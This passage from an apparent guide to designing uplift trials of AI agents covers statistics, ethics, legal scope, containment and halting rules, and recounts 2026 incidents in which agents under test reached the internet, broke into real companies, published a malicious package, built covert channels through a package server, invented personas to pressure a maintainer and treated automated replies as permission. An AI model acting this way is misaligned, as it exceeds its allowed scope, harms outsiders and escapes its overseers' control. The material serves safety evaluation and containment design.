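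Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to the financial stage by using real money. In their fourth experiment, 2,888 people had a short text conversation and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some talked to professional fundraisers, and a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

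The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the human fundraisers, which is correct for the increases over the control group but not for the total amounts given. If the control group had given 40 pence on average, people would have given about 61 pence after talking to the AI and 47 pence after talking to a fundraiser, or 1.3 times as much with the AI. Much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers.

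A donation is a better stand-in for a fraudulent payment than a click or an app, because the person gives up something of value. But the money was a small bonus and the charity is well known, so people had little reason to be suspicious. A fraudster would have to overcome suspicion and ask for far more. In the same researchers' political experiments, people could hardly tell the persuaders' inaccurate claims from the accurate ones, which suggests that a dishonest appeal might also work. Hackenburg and colleagues found no remaining effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. That would matter less to a thief, who needs only one payment, than to a charity that needs regular donors.

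These experiments compare AI with trained or professional people, and none of them gives novices an agent to direct. An uplift trial would have to add that arm, which creates a statistical problem, because the results would depend on the senders as well as the targets. Suppose that each arm has 20 novices and each novice contacts 25 targets. The 500 targets provide less information than 500 independent ones, because a skilful novice raises the success rate for all 25. The usual correction is

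effective number of targets = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of novices, m is the number of targets each one contacts, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes due to differences between novices. If ρ is 0.1, the 500 targets give about as much information as 147 independent ones. Recruiting more novices would help more than giving each novice more people to contact. The organisers should also randomly assign targets to novices, so that the most trusting targets do not all end up in one arm.

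### A real network with the owner's permission

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on a working university network with about 8,000 machines. Penetration testing means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Ten security professionals, each paid $2,000, spent up to ten hours looking for weaknesses, as did several AI agents. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, ranked above nine of the ten professionals. Its better version submitted 11 findings, of which nine were valid.

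The harmless task was to demonstrate and report a weakness instead of stealing data or causing damage. This closely resembles a real break-in, because nobody had planted the weaknesses and the network was as untidy as real networks are. It is weaker evidence about whether an attacker could do the same without being stopped, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals also had student-level accounts on the network, which an outsider would first have to obtain.

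The scoring rewarded participants for going beyond finding a weakness. Each finding earned points for how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to exploit and how serious it was. If the participant only confirmed that the weakness existed, the researchers replaced the exploitation points with a small penalty:

score if exploited = D + E + W

score if only confirmed = D − 0.2E + W

D is how hard a weakness is to detect, E is how hard it is to exploit, and W is how serious it is, from 1 to 8. A critical weakness with D = 3 and E = 3 scores 14 if the participant exploits it and 10.4 otherwise. Giving more points for exploitation makes sense as a measure of skill, but exploitation is also the step most likely to break something. The professionals received a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to take that risk, but novices in a trial that paid by score would have one.

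Organisers also cannot reset a real network between participants, as they can a cyber range. If the owner repairs each weakness as soon as somebody reports it, later participants face a harder target, but waiting until the trial ends leaves real users exposed for longer. The organisers could have the owner repair the most serious weaknesses at once and compare the arms only on weaknesses that stayed open throughout. They should also run both arms at the same time, so that repairs affect them equally.

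### Buying from a supplier

Some attacks require materials, and a trial may need to test whether an agent helps a novice buy them. Undercover purchases by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, offer a precedent. The GAO's 2022 report *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* describes how its investigators posed as private companies and bought radioactive material from two American vendors, who did not know about the test. The investigators refused the shipments on delivery, so they never took possession of the material, which went back to the sellers.

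The harmless act in this case was ordering and paying for the goods without accepting them, a very close stand-in for acquisition because only the last step is missing. But experienced investigators made the purchases, and there was no control arm. The case therefore shows that the purchase was possible, but does not show how often a novice would succeed, with or without an agent.

A university or AI company should not copy this method by itself, because GAO investigates for the legislature, whereas a private researcher who deceives a seller may commit fraud. The organisers can instead reach a written agreement with a supplier's management. At least one manager would know about the trial and be able to cancel any order, while the sales staff would handle orders as usual. The product would be harmless, and the supplier would cancel each order before dispatch or send the goods to a locked store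 that participants cannot enter. The organisers would measure whether the supplier accepted the order.

This arrangement is safer but less realistic. A supplier normally checks dangerous products more strictly than harmless ones, so an order for a harmless product might meet no obstacle. The supplier could ask its staff to treat the product as restricted during the trial. Even then, a success would apply only to that supplier, and firms that volunteer for such a test may have better checks than those that refuse.

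### Deception, debriefing and people who never agreed

Full disclosure would ruin many of these experiments, because people who expect a trick behave differently. The studies varied in how much they deceived people. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to a human. Heiding and colleagues told volunteers to expect marketing emails but sent them phishing emails. Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that both partners were people and instructed the agent to deny being an AI.

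The ethics board for the romance-scam study approved this deception on four conditions: the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, disclosure would have defeated the study's purpose, no honest alternative was feasible, and volunteers would receive an immediate debriefing with the option to delete their data. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may never deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

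Whether the study met the first condition is debatable. Everyday messaging rarely includes a week of attention modelled on scammers' tactics, and one volunteer said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". But the researchers excluded people in severe distress, banned romantic conversation and kept the study to seven days to limit emotional attachment. They report no adverse events. A longer study would imitate the crime more closely but be much harder to justify.

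A debriefing tells people what really happened and why. It can also benefit them, as when Heiding and colleagues taught their volunteers how to recognise phishing. Its timing affects the results, because people who learn the truth early may warn others. If the targets know each other, organisers should debrief everyone on the same day, even though this leaves some people deceived for longer.

Review boards sometimes waive individual consent. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), employees of a company received simulated phishing emails under such a waiver, without knowing about the study. The researchers argue that they added little risk because the company already ran such tests and its employees knew that. Their argument is reasonable for that company, but it would not justify sending the first simulated attack to people who had never heard of the practice, or letting a manager see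 who had failed.

The novices who direct the agent need different treatment from the targets. If the novices believed that a target was a real victim, the organisers would be asking them to commit what they think is a crime. The organisers should tell them that every target is staged or has given permission, even if knowing this makes them bolder than a real attacker would be.

Using agents makes it more likely that a trial will affect people who did not consent to it. Heiding and colleagues' tool searched the web for each volunteer and could include in the profile the volunteer's colleagues, who had not joined the study. It also produced inaccurate profiles for 4% of participants. If an agent sent 2,000 messages and chose the wrong address once in 200, ten strangers would receive a fraudulent message. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), in which AI bots telephoned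 volunteers, reduced the possible harm by collecting no real personal information during the calls. This precaution would also protect a stranger who answered a wrong number.

The organisers should decide before the trial what they will do if the agent's message reaches a stranger by mistake. Somebody should contact the person quickly, explain that the message was part of a study and give them a way to complain. The organisers should also inform the ethics board, delete the person's data and leave any response out of the results. Even if the response is evidence that the agent is persuasive, they had no right to collect it.

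### Written authorisation and its limits

Permission to attack a computer must come from someone entitled to give it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers both access without authorisation and access that exceeds it. A written scope is therefore a legal protection as well as a technical instruction. It should list the permitted systems, the forbidden actions, the dates and the people who can stop the test, and state that AI agents will take part.

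The university in the study by Lin and colleagues already had a vulnerability disclosure policy, under which it promised not to pursue people who look for weaknesses within the policy's rules. The researchers limited testing to 12 listed sections of the network, which excluded the university's other systems and those of outside vendors and cloud providers. Excluding vendors and cloud providers is important because a university can't authorise an attack on a company that stores its data. The rules also banned phishing, service outages, account lockouts and permanent damage to data. If an action seemed more likely to cause harm than to be useful, participants had to stop and ask for permission.

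Such limits also leave common methods of attack untested. Criminals often combine phishing with the exploitation of technical weaknesses, but the network study excluded phishing, and the phishing studies stopped once the recipient clicked. Testing the whole sequence would require permission from the network's owner and approval from an ethics board to deceive the network's users.

No agent left the permitted scope in the network study, but only five agent runs produced any findings. Zero violations in five runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 45%. Organisers should plan for a violation, especially since agents under test accidentally reached real organisations in 2026.

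The authorisation covers only what an agent does within the agreed scope. It is less clear who would be liable for what it does outside. A participant who did not tell the agent to leave the scope may not have intended the access, which matters under both laws. But the British Act also covers people who recklessly impair a computer's operation, and organisers who know that agents sometimes ignore boundaries can't easily claim to be surprised when one does. Organisers should get legal advice before the trial and agree in writing who will be responsible for the agent's actions.

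Whoever is supervising the agent should immediately stop it, keep the logs and tell the owner of the authorised network. The owner of the other system also needs to know what the agent touched and when. The organisers should not go back into that system to check for damage, because they would be entering it without permission again, this time deliberately.

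## Keeping the agent inside the experiment

Containment means the technical and physical measures that keep every effect of a trial inside it. Between April and July 2026, agents under test reached real organisations from evaluations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute ran or commissioned. No novices took part, but the agents attacked the kind of range that an uplift trial would use, so its organisers can learn from what went wrong.

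### Machines that everyone thought were offline

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had got onto the internet and broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, had built the environments. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither knew this.

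In four of the six runs, the invented target shared its name with a real website. Claude broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the roughly one hour it was available. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, so organisers can't rely on victims to report a containment failure.

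Irregular's error affected other developers too. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that a model had exploited a real website during an Irregular test that should have been offline. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed outside service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a full retrospective.

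Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test that was also supposed to have no internet access, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google made sure the companies knew and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. But it saw no need to announce the case because, in Google's view, its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That view is generous, since Gemini was already inside the companies' systems when it recognised that they were real and stopped.

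Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario. Its engineers usually check that an invented company name doesn't belong to anybody, but this time they missed a little-known website. Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, so the two accounts disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular has since disabled the affected evaluation and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each setup with the customer and to check invented names again before every run, because people register new domains all the time. Anthropic has promised to check its vendors more rigorously.

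### A boundary that the agents broke through

The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, began in OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not given the agents internet access or, in most cases, any means of contacting one another. But the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. They turned it into a message board and a way onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their test problems.

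Besides breaching Hugging Face, the agents got into the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI has since begun building more isolated environments and has added network controls meant to ensure that one compromised service no longer gives access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also investing in automated attacks that continuously test its own boundaries. The company deactivated, encrypted and restricted access to the research model that had done most of the damage, according to an incident update from OpenAI (2026).

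These failures call for different precautions. At Irregular, everyone assumed there was a boundary, but there was none. A simple connection test would have revealed this. OpenAI had tested its boundary but still lost control of it because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. More of the same testing might not have helped, but fewer connections or a second, independent boundary probably would have.

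### What the UK institute's 122 runs imply

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. The institute gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

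In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". The institute accepts part of the blame. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It now requires a justification for internet access and is building finer network controls into its ranges. In October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

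If a trial had 40 runs under the same conditions, the chance of at least one run with an unsanctioned action would be

1 − (1 − 10/122)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.97

This average combines very different models. UK AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the 10 runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Chance of at least one in 40 runs |
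|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | More than 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 69% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | Unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8%) | 97% |

The formula also treats the runs as independent, but some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. This clustering makes it somewhat more likely that a trial has either no such runs or several.

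The 97% does not apply to a sealed trial. UK AISI's agents only had to try something, because nothing blocked their way to the internet. In a sealed range they would also have to get past the boundary, and while it holds, outsiders are safe however often the agents try. But when a boundary fails, it may be open for the whole trial, as it was at Irregular. The risk is therefore roughly the chance that the boundary is open multiplied by the chance that an agent then goes through it. If the organisers have a 2% chance of having left the range online by mistake, and the agents behave as they did in July, the result is

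0.02 × 0.97 ≈ 0.019

The risk to outsiders in the whole trial is then about 2%, and the organisers can reduce it further by checking the boundary.

### The layers of containment

The most important layer is to start every machine in the range without an internet connection. The organisers then add only the necessary connections, one at a time, with a written reason for each. This protects outsiders whatever the agent tries. One connection is hard to avoid, because most leading models run on their developers' computers and the agent has to exchange text with them. The organisers can keep the program that calls the model outside the range and let it send in only the agent's commands. The machines that the agent controls then need no connection to the internet.

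The agent will still need software and documentation. The organisers can fetch copies in advance and store them on a server inside the range, instead of letting the agent download them. This server must be offline too, because the package service's own connection exposed OpenAI. The organisers can use pilot runs to find out what agents request. They should then leave the collection unchanged during the trial, so that later participants do not get a better one than earlier participants.

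Throwaway credentials limit the damage if an agent finds a password or takes one out of the range. The organisers create every account and key for the trial, make sure it works nowhere else, and cancel it afterwards. Participants should not log in to their own email or cloud storage from the range, because the agent could then act in their name. In the UK incident, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token for a real website that another company's agent had left in public.

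Giving each participant separate machines stops one participant's agent from interfering with another's and keeps the participants' results independent. Resetting the machines between runs removes what earlier agents left behind, but agents running at the same time could still communicate through any service they can all write to. OpenAI's agents did this through directory names. Each participant therefore needs either a separate copy of the package server or a read-only one.

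A written scope lists what the agent may touch, which guards against honest mistakes. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access but had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. It now thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had clearly listed the permitted systems. UK AISI's instructions listed the permitted networks and several forbidden systems, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. A better scope would also cover the unexpected, for example by instructing the agent to treat any unlisted system as real and leave it alone. The organisers can do this without revealing which of the listed systems are copies.

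Agents are more likely to ignore the scope if they can't complete the task within it. Before the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These were 22% of the problems but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. In some of UK AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the permitted area. Organisers should therefore confirm that every task has a permitted solution, and should let a participant whose agent is stuck move on, as the two-hour limit per stage does in the dummy-records trial.

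The developer's ordinary safeguards provide another layer of protection, but evaluators often remove them. When OpenAI re-ran the evaluation with the software and instructions of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. If the attacker in the threat model has only an ordinary subscription, as in the dummy-records trial, leaving the safeguards on makes the trial both safer and more realistic. An attacker who runs an open-weight model has no such safeguards, so a trial of that threat has to rely more on the other layers.

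### Physical work and purchases

In a laboratory, a locked inventory serves the same purpose as a network boundary. The agent can see a list of available materials and request them, but a staff member unlocks the store and hands over only what the current task needs. Staff weigh or count what is returned. This guards against an agent that requests harmless materials one by one and combines them into something the safety review did not cover.

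When the agent fills in an order to an outside supplier, a person must check the product, quantity, price and delivery address before the order is sent. If 40 participants place five orders a day and each check takes two minutes, the checks take 6.7 hours a day. Someone who approves 200 orders a day may stop reading them carefully, so the organisers should limit the number of orders or share the work among several people.

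The agent's software should make it impossible to send an order without a person's approval. A rule that the agent must ask first is weaker, because agents have misread messages as permission. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent wrote "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. The person who releases the orders should use written criteria and not know which arm an order comes from. Otherwise they might refuse more orders from one arm and distort the comparison. If the trial measures whether novices can place a correct order, a correct order should count as a success even if the person blocks it.

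### What a sealed trial loses

A real novice's agent would have the internet, where it could download an unusual tool or read about a recently discovered flaw. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this reason, and that scenarios lose realism without it. How much realism they lose depends on the task. A trial of online fraud makes little sense without some form of internet, but an attack on a small firm's file server may need only common tools that the organisers can copy in advance. According to Mathur, UK AISI gave agents no internet access in any of its runs on Zero Energy, and two models still finished the range. Less capable agents may depend more on outside help.

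Organisers can estimate how much containment lowers the success rate by logging every request for something the test range doesn't contain. Suppose 28 of 40 agent-assisted participants succeed (70%), and in four of the 12 failures the agent had asked for a missing tool. If having the tool would have led all four to succeed, the success rate would have been 80%. The organisers can then report a success rate of 70% to 80%. The true figure could be higher, since an agent that knows it is offline may not ask for missing tools.

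Sealing the range can also make the comparison between the arms unfair. If the control arm can search the live web on a second computer, but participants with an agent have only the stored copies, the trial will understate the uplift. Participants in both arms should therefore have the same kind of second computer, with no agent on it, and use it only for reading.

An agent could also get outside the experiment through a participant. If it can't create an account on a website, it might ask the participant to do it, and a novice may not see why this matters. The organisers can explain beforehand that participants must refuse such requests, keep phones out of the room, and block uploads and new accounts on the second computer. They should also record when an agent makes such a request and whether the participant agrees, because this helps show how much control a novice has over the agent.

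For a network attack, a sealed range with a good collection of copies seems the better choice, because the organisers can estimate the lost realism afterwards but can't undo a break-in at a stranger's company. If the threat model requires a live website, they can open a connection to that site alone, with its owner's agreement.

### Simulating the outside world

A simulated internet keeps more of the realism. The organisers build imitations of public websites, code repositories and email services inside the range, so the agent can appear to leave without affecting anyone. This also lets them measure how often an agent goes out of scope, which would be unethical to test on real companies.

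Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, again switching off the cyber classifiers and counting how often the model completed a supply-chain attack outside the test's scope. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they install. GPT-6 Astra carried one out in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive simulated developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

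The institute then changed the instructions to limit the scope to a list of local systems. Even so, GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out a complete attack on the simulated internet. A clear scope is therefore useful, but it can't replace a closed boundary.

GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In an uplift trial, the request would go to the novice, who may approve the action without understanding it. The organisers should disable automatic replies and record what the novice decides, since a novice who approves the action has taken part in the violation.

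UK AISI says the main limitation of the experiment is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Agents also mistake real environments for simulations. In the run that put malicious software on 15 real systems, Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks gave the year as 2026. An agent's good behaviour in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe with a real connection.

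A simulated internet is expensive to build and contains only the sites and people its designers thought of. UK AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing models, but warns that evaluators also need to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. The agent's success rate also depends on how gullible the designers made the simulated people, such as the receptionist at an invented firm. The organisers should therefore report how often the agent attempted an attack as well as how often it succeeded.

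### Testing the isolation before participants arrive

The organisers can begin by listing every connection each machine should have. If a contractor runs the range, both sides should sign the list. Doing so might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Somebody then tries to reach a harmless outside server owned by the organisers from every machine in the range. All these attempts should fail, and a monitor at the boundary should record them, because a monitor that shows no traffic may be broken.

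The same person should test the boundaries inside the range, such as those between participants. This might have caught the router error on Zero Energy. The test should also cover company names, web addresses and telephone numbers. The organisers can also register the invented firm's domain so that nobody else can start using it during the trial.

Next, the organisers can instruct the strongest available agent to try to escape. This test is the most informative and the most dangerous, so it needs a second boundary that doesn't depend on the one being tested. They should repeat the test after every repair. OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

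The last step is a rehearsal, in which agents do the whole surrogate task without participants. Even a perfect rehearsal proves less than it seems to. If the true rate of breaches were 1% per run, the chance of seeing none in n runs would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore requires about 300 clean runs. They would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median for a successful run on Zero Energy. They would take nearly ten days at 15.4 hours each, with 20 running at a time.

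Even a breach rate of 1% per run would be too high, because a trial with 40 runs would have a 33% chance of at least one breach. To bring that chance below 5%, the organisers would have to show that the rate is below about 0.13% per run. That takes around 2,300 runs without a breach, and few trials have the resources for that many.

Rehearsal is also a poor way to find the kind of error Irregular made. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 300 rehearsals would have about a 3% chance of revealing the problem, whereas one attempt to contact an outside server would have revealed the open connection immediately. The organisers should do direct checks first and use rehearsals to look for problems nobody thought to check for.

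A clean rehearsal is evidence only about the agent that took part in it. UK AISI's simulation found no supply-chain attacks by GPT-5.5 but many by GPT-6 Astra, so 300 clean runs with an older model would be little evidence of how its successor would behave. The organisers should use the same version of the agent in the rehearsal and the trial, and repeat the rehearsal if the developer replaces that version.

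## Live monitoring and rules for halting a trial

A boundary that passes every rehearsal can still fail during the trial, so somebody has to watch the participants and their agents and be able to stop them. Organisers may stop a trial for safety, to prevent harm when, for example, an agent reaches a stranger's server. They may also stop it for statistical reasons, to save effort when the results already settle the question or further runs are unlikely to settle it.

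Different people should decide on safety stops and statistical stops. A safety stop can't wait for a meeting, so everyone on duty should have the authority to order one alone, without knowing which arm is ahead. A statistical stop requires comparing the arms partway through, which the organisers should leave to an independent person or committee. Otherwise the people running the trial would lose the blinding that made Active Site's late change to the virus threshold defensible.

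### What to watch and how fast a person can react

| What | Who or what watches it | Warning sign | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's commands and written reasoning | A program that knows the trial's scope, with an operator on call | A command aimed at an unlisted machine | Less than a second, before the command runs |
| Network traffic | A monitor at the boundary that the agent cannot reach | Any connection to an outside address | Seconds |
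| The participant | A trained observer in the room | Distress, a phone, or opening an account for the agent | Minutes |
| The bench and any robot | A safety officer with an emergency stop | A spill or a container in the wrong place | Seconds |

The monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 can take about an hour to stop an agent, and an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in that time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This process would have been too slow for the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, which stayed online for about an hour.

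If an operator watching the screen needs a minute to notice a warning, read the command and press stop, an agent that acts every ten seconds will take six more actions in that time. The operator can still limit the damage, but reliably blocking the first harmful action requires a program.

Some harmful actions take a long time to prepare, which gives a monitor more chances to stop them. Anthropic reports that before Mythos 5 published the package, it looked for a free phone number and tried to get money to pay for one. It then found a free email provider and used the new address to open an account with the package registry. A rule to halt the run if the agent tried to open an account would have ended it before it affected anyone.

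Monitors can also have flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Organisers should therefore store the network record separately and compare it with the agent's log. If the network record shows a connection that is missing from the log, they should stop the run.

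Watching participants also protects the comparison between the arms. Active Site installed software on the study laptops that recorded which programs and websites people used. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm still admitted to occasionally using AI tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that excluding them did not change any conclusion. Secret use would do more damage in a trial of agents, because a control participant who used an agent for one afternoon might finish the whole task.

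### Approval, automatic stops and later review

The most cautious arrangement is for a staff member to approve actions before they happen, but approving every action is impractical. At 15 seconds each, a run with 2,000 actions would need more than eight hours of approvals, which is longer than the session. Staff could instead approve only risky actions, such as sending a message, placing an order, opening an account or deleting data. If there are 20 of these, the approvals take five minutes. The organisers should stop the participant's clock during each check, or the agent-assisted arm will have less time to work than the control arm.

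The staff member's approval must also stay separate from the participant's, because the trial partly measures whether a novice notices that an agent is about to do something reckless. The staff member should therefore see the action only after the participant has approved it, and should give no reason for a refusal.

An automatic stop is much faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to end any run that goes outside its scope.

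False alarms are the main cost. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000. In a run of 2,000 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

In an arm of 40 people, the classifier would wrongly end about seven runs. Control participants working by hand take far fewer actions, so nearly all the lost runs would come from the agent-assisted arm, and the trial would understate the uplift. It would be better for the program to freeze the run and let an operator decide within a few minutes whether it should continue.

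Reviewing the logs afterwards can reveal patterns that no single action shows, such as a series of harmless requests that add up to something dangerous, but it comes too late to prevent harm. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling often misses rare events. A reviewer who read a random 10% of the transcripts and recognised every harmful run among them would have had only a 47% chance of finding any of the six that the company later found.

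An uplift trial has far fewer runs, so the organisers can review all of them, ideally before the next participants start. The computing cost of monitoring is no obstacle. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so monitoring would add about $34 per run, or $1,350 for 40 runs. An operator present throughout would probably cost several times as much.

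A sensible combination is to block unlisted connections automatically, require approval for actions that nobody can undo, and review every log the same day.

### A model set of halting rules

A run here means one participant's attempt at the task. The thresholds in the table are suggestions, which organisers should adjust to their own task and agent.

| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence to keep | Condition for restart |
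|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The agent or participant tries to reach an unlisted system, account or person | The monitoring program freezes the run, and the operator ends or releases it within five minutes | The full log, the network record, a saved copy of the machines and the stage reached | After a false alarm, the run resumes from the saved copy with the lost time restored. After a confirmed attempt, it stays closed |
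| Run | The participant wants to stop or is in distress, or there is a hazard at the bench | The participant, the observer or the safety officer | The time, the reason and photographs of the bench | The participant wants to continue, and the safety officer has cleared the bench |
| Arm | Three runs in the arm have ended after confirmed attempts, or the developer has replaced the model | A safety lead who takes no part in scoring | All logs from the arm, the model version and the instructions | The organisers have found the cause and repeated the boundary tests with the same agent, and the independent monitor agrees |
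| Trial | An action affects a real outsider, the boundary or a monitor stops working, or somebody suffers a serious injury | Anyone on duty can stop the trial, but only the independent monitor and the ethics board can restart it | Everything above for all runs, and a timeline of who knew what and when | The organisers have told the people affected, an outside tester has failed to get past the repaired boundary, and the ethics board has approved in writing |

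When an agent tries to leave the range and is blocked, only that run ends. The whole trial ends if the agent affects a real outsider. A blocked attempt harms nobody and gives useful information about the agent, and if every such attempt stopped the trial, few trials of a bold agent would finish.

UK AISI's results can help organisers set the threshold for halting an arm. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unsanctioned actions (1 in 35 runs), an arm of 40 runs would have about an 11% chance of reaching three such actions. At Mythos 5's rate (9 in 43), the chance is over 99%, and the third would come after about 14 runs on average. A threshold of three would therefore usually let an arm with Sol's rate finish and halt one with Mythos 5's rate early. These rates come from agents with open internet access, so organisers should check them against their own rehearsals.

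When the organisers pause the agent-assisted arm, they should also pause new runs in the control arm. Otherwise the control arm finishes weeks earlier, perhaps with different staff or easier access to outside help, and the trial no longer compares people working under the same conditions. If a trial has several agent-assisted arms and one agent proves too dangerous, the organisers can close that arm permanently and continue with the others.

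Staff should be able to stop a run without justifying it first, but restarting should require evidence. Under OpenAI's rule, for example, staff have to pause unless they can show that the alarm was false. The decision to dismiss an alarm also needs written criteria. In some cases at Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false positives, which left flawed training environments in use for too long. An operator who knows that the trial loses a participant with each stop is also tempted to dismiss alarms.

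Resetting the network after each run erases evidence, including the agent's files and any accounts it created, so after halting a trial the organisers should postpone the reset until someone has copied the machines. In a laboratory, stopping a robot instantly may be dangerous if it is holding an open container, so the safety officer should define a safe resting position for it beforehand. The organisers should also trigger every rule during the rehearsal and time the response.

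### Monitoring boards and stopping boundaries

Medical researchers have used independent monitoring boards since the early 1960s. The experts on a board regularly review a trial's accumulating data and recommend whether the sponsor should continue, change or stop the trial. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, notes in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) that the board is often the only group that can see how the arms compare before the trial ends. The FDA strongly recommends a board when participants risk death or serious illness, but requires one only for certain emergency research without individual consent.

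Every look at the results creates another opportunity to mistake chance for an effect. If researchers test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, the overall risk of a false positive is about 8%. Statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence at the early looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one such boundary in 1979:

zₖ = C × √(K / k)

K is the number of planned looks, k is the number of the current look, and zₖ is how many standard errors apart the arms must be. The constant C keeps the overall false-positive risk at 5%. With two looks, C is about 1.98, so the boundary is 2.80 halfway and 1.98 at the end. The simpler Haybittle–Peto boundary allows an early stop only if p is below 0.001 and leaves the final test almost unchanged.

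The table applies these boundaries to the invented trial after half of the participants have finished, assuming 3 of the 20 people in the control arm have succeeded.

| Boundary | p needed halfway | Successes needed among 20 people with the agent | p needed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
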